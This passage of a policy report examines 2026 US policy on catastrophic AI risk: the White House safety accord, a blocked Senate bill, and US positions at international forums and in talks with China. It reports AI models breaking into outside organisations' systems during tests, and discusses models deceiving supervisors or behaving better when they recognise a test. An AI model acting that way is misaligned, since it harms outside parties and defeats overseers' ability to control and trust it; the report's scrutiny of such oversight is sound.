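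No agency appears to have publicly penalised a company over the incidents or restricted any of the models involved. By contrast, in June the Commerce Department had used export controls against Fable 5 three days after its release because its safeguards could be bypassed, though there was no known victim. The cases differ, since Fable 5 was on sale to the public and the models in the July disclosures were being tested. But officials still acted much more forcefully against possible misuse by people than against models that had attacked outsiders.

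### Who tests for deception and autonomy?

| Body | What it tests or must develop | Known public results on autonomy or deception |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Companies' models, with priority to hacking, biology and chemical weapons | Joint tests with Britain in 2024 of how well OpenAI's o1 did software and AI development |
| National Security Agency | Hacking ability, in classified tests | None |
| Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Standard methods for testing the AI they use, due on 3 October 2026 | None |

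CAISI has also published results from a 2025 test of whether outsiders could use malicious instructions to divert DeepSeek's agents from their tasks. A hijacked agent is out of its user's control, but someone else is directing it. CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of whether an American frontier model deceives its supervisors on its own. It may have done such work privately, since it publishes few of its evaluations.

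Hacking tests give some evidence about autonomy, since a model that attacks a whole simulated network unaided can clearly pursue a long task. But the testers asked for the attack, so its success gives little evidence about whether the model respects limits.

Even a bad test result would not trigger a federal requirement. Trump's definition of a covered frontier model is based only on hacking ability, so a model that deceived its testers but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Under NSPM-11, an agency should not adopt a model it cannot control, but the developer could still sell that model to everyone else.

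California has gone further. Under SB 53, the largest developers must tell the state if a model deceives them to get around their controls, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. They must also report a loss of control that causes death or injury. The incidents of 2026 might not meet either condition, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the harm was modest.

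### A matter for the companies?

One case for leaving the problem to developers is that catastrophic loss of control remains speculative. Obama's advisers thought so in 2016, and David Sacks was still dismissing predictions of disaster in 2025. The incidents give this view some support, because the models were mostly following instructions to hack, in badly configured tests. A government that regulated in response to the most frightening headlines could easily have written rules for AI systems that defy their operators, when the immediate need was to check a test's network connection.

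Developers are also better placed to act because they train the models, hold the records and can change a test environment in a day. They made changes after the incidents. Deception is difficult to measure too, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Officials could set a fairly objective threshold for hacking skill, but there is no agreed equivalent for honesty, and a poor test could reassure people about a dangerous model.

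These are good arguments against a licensing rule based on deception tests, but less convincing arguments for having no rule. The break-ins harmed organisations that had no part in the tests, and companies under competitive pressure may spend too little on preventing harm to others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes the company's own decisions to put safety before speed from efforts to stop the whole field racing to cut corners. The company says those wider efforts need coordination between government and industry that outsiders can verify. Anthropic might benefit from slowing its rivals, but it faces the same competitive pressure they do.

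Some people saw OpenAI's incident as a "warning shot", according to AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026). The incident does not show that loss of control is more likely than a biological attack or a large cyberattack, and the evidence on those two risks also changed quickly. But federal policy covers loss of control the least of the three. DNA screening and pre-release tests now target the other two, while loss of control is addressed by a research recommendation, conditions on what the security agencies buy, and a set of voluntary promises.

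The lack of a duty to report incidents would be the easiest gap to fill, because such a duty requires no agreement about superintelligence and no reliable test for deception. A kill switch would also be of little use until that duty existed. Even if officials had had the power to halt OpenAI's models in July, they would not have known to use it, since OpenAI itself learned of the break-in from the victim.

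## What did AI companies promise in the September 2026 White House accord?

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised Trump that they would monitor their frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A separate internal team and an outside auditor would check the monitoring, and a committee of directors would oversee all of it. The accord deals with loss of control more directly than Trump's June order. But it is voluntary, has no penalties and lets each company decide how strict its controls are.

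### The four promises

Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social, as a page of text and a page of signatures. The text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text.

The first layer is monitoring by the company itself, which must track the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is plainly a response to that summer's break-ins. Monitoring during training is useful because a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it, as Anthropic's research model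 did.

For the second layer, the company must "empower an internal team" to make sure that the monitoring works and that any problems are fixed. Because this team checks other people's work, it needs enough authority to be heard. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI already had people raising concerns, but no one was required to heed them.

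The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and must make sure the company deals with what they find. This could help with the problem the New York Times described, because a warning would reach people who can overrule the chief executive. It may help less at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

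The accord relies on each company to correct failures in its own controls, and it has no penalty for a company that ignores the promises altogether. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Mascellino, said AI firms should police themselves. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might break consumer protection law, which forbids deceiving customers, but enforcing a safety promise that way would be slow and uncertain.

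### Which risks the accord names

The companies named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the same three subjects Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025. They added alignment and unintended hacking, so the accord also covers part of the loss-of-control problem. The wording is "areas like" these, so a company could monitor for other dangers too.

The accord's text does not name nuclear or radiological weapons, self-replication or theft of model weights. It also leaves out deception, though a company that took alignment seriously would have to look for it. It does not mention discrimination, privacy violations or other present harms.

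The companies also did not promise in the accord to slow down, although Free Press Journal reported that technology executives had suggested before the meeting that developers do so or risk losing control. The companies did not specify any finding that would make them delay or cancel a release.

### Who signed, and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and its president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. Elon Musk was the sixth signatory. Mascellino lists him under xAI, whereas TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* lists him under SpaceX, as did the White House in December. Both names refer to the same AI business, because SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026.

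Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable companies that did not sign the accord, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the White House lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Both companies had made Biden's voluntary commitments in July 2023, and Microsoft had agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models. Apple and IBM also made the earlier commitments but did not sign the accord. Of the six signatories, only Musk's company had not previously made safety promises to the White House.

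### What "Super Intelligence" means in the title

On the day of the accord, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that changes the government's name for ordinary AI. It is Executive Order 14434, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). So the accord's title does not mean that the companies have built a machine more intelligent than people, or that they have promised to control one.

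The order tells the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and says it "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies do not have to change documents they have already issued. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order sets no date for agencies to switch and defines super intelligence by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence.

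Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a law defining the new term. The White House does not appear to have published a draft. Trump seems more interested in how the name sounds than in any claim about what the technology can do. Giella reports that Trump said "It's not artificial, it's super" on 4 December and has called people who don't use the term "the enemy".

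Below its title, the accord avoids the confusion, since its promises refer to "frontier models".

### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, after the six companies met its AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs are three people Trump had earlier chosen to lead other bodies: Emil Michael for Pentagon research, Scott Kupor for the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson for the Federal Trade Commission. Kupor was previously a senior executive at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders had accused Biden's officials of planning an AI cartel.

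Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| What each company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
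| Aim to have independent directors meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check. By the new year, outsiders should be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap, and reporters can ask which auditor it has hired. But most of the dates are for setting things up. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan notes that the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

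The first two deadlines should be easy to meet for companies that already have large safety teams and use outside testers. Nvidia, which is better known for chips than for models, and Musk's company, which had made no such promises to Biden, may have more to do.

### What the auditors will do

The accord depends heavily on the outside auditor, the only one of its four layers that is not part of the company. The accord leaves four important questions open.

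The auditors may not be independent, because the companies choose and presumably pay them. A company could hire a firm that already runs its safety tests, and that firm would then be judging its own work. Irregular, for example, helped run the tests in which Anthropic's and Meta's models broke into real organisations. The House bill on security audits would partly address this by having the Commerce Department accredit auditors.

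An auditor's access might be limited to reading policies and interviewing staff, or might include examining an unreleased model with its safeguards off. An auditor would need that kind of access to the model to discover that the company's own tests had missed something.

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. For example, if a company planned to test for help with bioweapons by asking a model ten blunt questions, and did so every time, its control would be working as intended. Companies are also to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, which makes the assessment harder. Those standards will be "internal", so the six companies may end up with six different ones.

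The companies promised to send audit findings to their own directors. They did not promise to share the findings with the public, CAISI or the task force.

AI developers do not yet have agreed rules like those for financial audits. The auditor of a listed American company checks its accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write, and publishes an opinion. The law also limits what other services the auditor can sell to that client. Investors rely on these rules and the published opinion as well as on the auditor's skill. The six AI companies did promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and those meetings could matter more than the first round of audits.

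### How it compares with July 2023

| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Six companies |
| Risks | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, self-copying, bias and others | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, alignment |
| When companies check models | Before major public releases | During training and deployment |
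| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help test models | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Board of directors | No specific role | An independent committee oversees the work |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from theft | No specific promise |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities and limits | No specific promise |
| Deadlines | None | None at first; added in December |
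| Penalties | None | None |
| Future law | Promises last until regulation covers the same issues | Signatories accept that law may follow |

The accord's commitments on how a company should organise its safety work are stronger than those on what it must disclose to outsiders. This is a serious weakness, because a lack of public evidence already made the 2023 commitments hard to check. An outsider who scored the accord as Wang and colleagues scored those commitments could probably confirm that the teams, auditors and committees existed, but learn very little about whether they worked.

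The accord does not cancel the 2023 commitments, so the five companies that made both sets of promises are still supposed to publish reports and protect their model weights.

### Is self-policing enough?

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". When a reporter asked why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." David Sacks also welcomed the accord and said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

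Other supporters gave better reasons. Huang argued that safety doesn't conflict with innovation because it is how a company earns trust. Zuckerberg similarly stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Companies that want to sell AI agents to banks and hospitals have a commercial reason to show that the agents won't break into computer systems. The argument is weaker for dangers that customers don't bear, such as a stranger using a model to make a pathogen.

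Speed is a stronger argument. The companies signed about two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins, while the White House took 18 months to replace its rules on DNA screening. Promises are also easier to revise than laws, and companies that meet regularly can update a standard as soon as a new model makes it obsolete.

The accord could also lead to legislation. The signatories accepted that Congress or regulators might eventually have good reason to make the four layers compulsory. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, wanted to start by working out which self-imposed rules the industry could operate under, and suggested some form of certification similar to international quality standards. If the companies' controls work, Congress would have a tested model to copy. Companies would also find it awkward to call a law impossible to follow when they had already promised to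 do what it required.

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximise profit for shareholders instead. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. Sam Altman said that day that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the accord has no way to stop a company that puts profit ahead of safety.

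Amodei, a signatory whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". That seems about right. The board committees and dates improve on what Biden obtained, but they mainly help a company that wants to catch its own mistakes. The government's power over a reckless company still comes from outside the accord, chiefly from the export controls it used against Anthropic in June.

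### The Senate bill blocked the same day

Earlier on 29 September, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He sought unanimous consent, which lets one senator stop a bill. Ted Cruz objected, so the Senate did not vote on the bill.

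According to Roll Call, the bill would have:

- created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls;
- required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release;
- required them to put safety plans in place;
- required them to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

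The bill would have filled several of the accord's gaps by having someone other than the company write the standards and see the models. Its review period was also compulsory and longer than the 30-day maximum in Trump's June order. The reporting duty would have been new at the federal level, although a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, whatever the deadline.

Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". That concern is reasonable, since the department blocked Anthropic's models in June without publishing its evidence. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said Congress must not legislate hastily. Two years earlier, Cruz had treated the term "AI safety" as a pretext for controlling speech, but he now said he shared concerns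 about AI safety and was working on a catastrophic risk bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

Support for compulsory testing does not follow party lines exactly. Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued in the Washington Post that day for mandatory tests of models before deployment, on national security grounds. Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress could leave the matter alone.

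Congress has not produced a bill that can pass, despite agreement that something should happen. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that morning that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. House Speaker Mike Johnson left the White House lunch promising "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. Warner said he would keep trying. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, before the companies' minimum standards are due, so any law based on how well those standards work will have to come from the next one.

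## How has the US position on catastrophic AI risk changed in international forums?

Under Biden, the United States signed or proposed most of the main international statements on AI, including several on weapons, hacking and loss of control. Under Trump, it has opposed any global authority over AI, and in November 2026 it did not join a declaration on those three dangers. But Trump's officials have also opened talks with China on AI risk, and American testers have continued to work with Britain's.

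| Date | Text | US response | Coverage of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Joined | Weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe AI | Proposed | Very little |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Signed | Weapons and models that evade oversight |
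| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Very little |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Signed | Very little |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Took part in the meeting but did not sign | Weapons, hacking and loss of control |

None of these is a treaty, so a government that ignores one breaks no law.

### Biden's agreements, 2023 and 2024

The G7 published the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order. The code sets out 11 voluntary steps for developers of the most advanced systems, including testing models before and after release. The risks it lists closely match the subjects that Biden's order required American companies to report on.

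Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "unintended issues of control". China signed too, making this the broadest agreement so far among governments that such risks were real. But the signatories promised only to study the risks together and meet again. Kamala Harris attended the summit after her London speech, in which she had extended the word "existential" to cover present harms.

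The United States then drafted the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, with more than 120 countries as co-sponsors, including China. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but it excludes military uses and is mainly about human rights and helping poorer countries benefit from the technology. That focus probably made it easier for so many governments to agree. In July the United States in turn co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capabilities.

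Companies made the most demanding promises, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), agreed to set limits beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy" any model they could not keep below those limits. Neither the July 2023 commitments nor the 2026 White House accord goes that far. However, each company sets its own limits, which weakens the Seoul promise.

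At the same summit, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement on severe risks. It covers AI models that help with biological or chemical weapons and models that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. China attended but did not sign.

Biden's officials dealt with China separately, and the two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

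Biden reached one specific agreement with China on 16 November 2024, when he and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden conceded little, because the Pentagon had adopted a similar rule in 2022. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had affirmed this together, but they did not agree on a way to verify compliance.

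Four days after the Lima meeting, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which chaired it. In a trial, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, none of which is a catastrophic risk. The purpose was to find out whether testers in different countries would get comparable results, which governments would need before they could agree on a common limit for anything more dangerous.

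### Paris and the UN, 2025

Vice President JD Vance told the next summit, in Paris on 11 February 2025, that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said this didn't mean that all safety concerns should "go out the window", though most accounts of the speech leave that out. The rules he criticised by name were European laws on online content and personal data, which have little to do with bioweapons or loss of control. Still, his message was that governments should focus on opportunity. The American delegation reportedly included no technical staff from the AI Safety Institute.

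The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 countries supported, including China, India and France. Britain also declined, but for a different reason. Vance had warned against too much regulation, whereas a British government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Because the statement contained so little on catastrophic risk, the US refusal to sign is weaker evidence of the US position on that risk than Vance's speech is.

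At the UN, the General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the United States did not force a vote. A month later, Trump promised the General Assembly an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. But the next day, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

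The two positions can be reconciled. The administration was willing to lead an international project on a particular weapon, but it would not let an international body make rules for American AI companies. It has roughly kept to that distinction since.

### The first half of 2026

In February 2026 the United States declined to back the second *International AI Safety Report*, although it had commented on earlier drafts. The report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with more than 100 experts, reviews research on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong. The Biden administration had supported the first edition, published in January 2025. Backing the report does not commit a government to any rules, so the refusal is harder to explain as a defence of American sovereignty. Officials do not appear to have given a detailed reason.

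The same month, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of its scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States also declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, as did China.

The United States did sign the declaration from that month's AI summit in New Delhi, which calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but leaves governments to decide how to achieve it. Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said at the summit that the country would "totally reject global governance of AI". This didn't contradict signing the declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading the technology's benefits.

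France hosted the G7 at Evian in June. The Paris Call, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists the group's AI meeting there among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation. It mentions no specific promise from the meeting, so it gives no sign that the United States accepted new obligations at Evian.

### Talks with China

By September 2026, American AI models had broken into outside organisations' systems, and Trump's officials were saying different things in public and in private. IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called early that month for guardrails and closer communication between the "world's two leading AI powers". On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before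 meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

Bessent had already met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, though it was the first only under Trump, since Biden's officials had held the Geneva talks two years earlier. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presented the exchange as part of wider consultations on trade.

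Trump also said that leaving AI alone was "China's position also", but Xi, standing beside him, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". According to the Chinese government's account, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

The White House published the results late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists a dialogue on "risks and benefits", which is due to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This is more than Biden's officials got from the Geneva talks, even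 though Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

The channel could be useful after an accident like those of the summer. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank during a test, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the US government. A prompt explanation could stop them from retaliating. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. American officials also couldn't explain an accident they hadn't heard about, and companies appear to have no federal duty to report such accidents to them.

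On 10 November Bessent went further, announcing that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States could benefit even if it distrusts China, since anyone can download many Chinese models, and making them safer would reduce the danger to Americans. But sharing details of American tests risks losing the advantages of keeping them secret. Bessent said that both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

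Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later Bessent said they had nonetheless agreed on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement's scope in two different ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

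A rule about "any" decision would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which allows some weapons to select their own targets. A rule about major operations would probably change nothing, because people already order those. Either version covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement. However, Biden and Xi's governments published that statement, whereas the Shenzhen agreement is known mainly from Bessent's television interview.

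The United States has kept competing with China alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent also argued that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

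### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a new declaration. The French government published it as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the Paris statement of 2025, it deals mainly with dangerous capabilities. The signatories promised to:

- build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on weapons, hacking and "loss of control";
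- publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format;
- share alerts about serious hacking incidents and failures to control AI;
- give whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns.

Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent took part but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, accepting promises that their government had not endorsed. Stanciuc counted six signatory countries, while the Dutch government lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

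The United States does not appear to have given an official public explanation. It may have objected to the promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, since Trump's own system is formally voluntary. Fear of global governance is a less convincing explanation, because the Call creates no international regulator. Its provisions on independent evaluation and internal oversight also resemble those in the White House accord, which Trump had praised six weeks earlier.

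CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call is weak. The criticism is fair, since the Call sets no shared limits on risk and developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", which gives a reluctant company considerable discretion. The United States therefore avoided few practical obligations by staying out, but it gave up a chance to join its allies in saying that loss of control deserves attention.

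### The request for a global framework

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted credible, independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

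The UN secretary-general told the Security Council the next day that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. He said AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The White House does not appear to have replied publicly by early December. It will probably reject the plan, because Trump had rejected global regulation in Shenzhen four days before Guterres spoke, and his officials have opposed independent international oversight more consistently than any other part of such plans. The General Assembly could adopt a framework without American support, but it would then lack the cooperation of the government with the most influence over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

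### Would shared rules make the United States safer?

One argument for shared rules is that they could keep competition from cutting testing short. An American and a Chinese developer might each want another month to test a new model, but skip it for fear that the other will release first. If both governments required the extra month, neither company would fall behind the other by waiting. Shared incident reports could also help one laboratory avoid a mistake that another had already made.

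Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's promises, followed by a global alert system. Sam Altman also asked for fast incident reporting, and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

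Critics answer that rules would bind the United States while its rivals ignored them. An American company that broke an agreement might face journalists, whistleblowers and lawsuits, while a Chinese laboratory might be able to break it in secret, since a training run can look much like ordinary work in a data centre. The worry has a precedent, since the Soviet Union joined the convention that bans biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

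Some governments also suspect that safety rules would protect American companies. At the same Security Council meeting, Pakistan warned that such measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of US chip controls. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his staff had tried to use closed American models to defend against OpenAI's break-in, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used a downloadable Chinese model instead. Restricting such models could weaken some defenders.

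Without verification, a strict limit on training or release could put the United States at a disadvantage, as critics argue. But this is a weak objection to the texts the United States has refused, because neither the Paris texts nor the *International AI Safety Report* could have stopped an American company from releasing a model. The administration itself imposed a much greater burden when it put export controls on Anthropic's models for 18 days that June.

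For the same reason, those texts would have done little to slow a race. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and Xi has repeatedly called for human control, but China also stayed out of the Paris Call. An agreement to report accidents is more promising because it requires neither side to slow down, and each has a selfish interest in preventing a misunderstanding. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also saw a shared risk alongside looming competition.

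If the United States stays out of broader international bodies, it will have less influence over the testing standards that developing countries adopt. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share the technology.

### Cooperation between testing bodies

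American testers continued to work with foreign counterparts under the second Trump administration, most clearly Britain's. The two countries' institutes had agreed to cooperate in April 2024 and jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year. In September 2025, seven months after Vance's speech, the two companies described further security testing by both CAISI and the British institute.

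That month Trump and the British government signed a technology agreement under which the two bodies would work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. Agreements with Japan and South Korea in October also provided for cooperation between CAISI and those countries' institutes. In December, because of trade disputes, the United States suspended talks on the British agreement, but the two bodies kept working together and in July 2026 published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

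The network of institutes also survived. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as CAISI's does, and describes work that an administration hostile to global governance can support. The network may now help carry out the Paris Call, which gives it a role in making test results easier to compare across countries. The United States helped found the network but did not sign the declaration.

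Most of the known joint work concerns hacking and the security of AI systems, the risks Trump's officials are most willing to act on at home. Evidence of recent joint testing for loss of control is much harder to find. The cooperation is also fairly easy to end, because it depends on agreements between agencies, which this administration or a later one could abandon.
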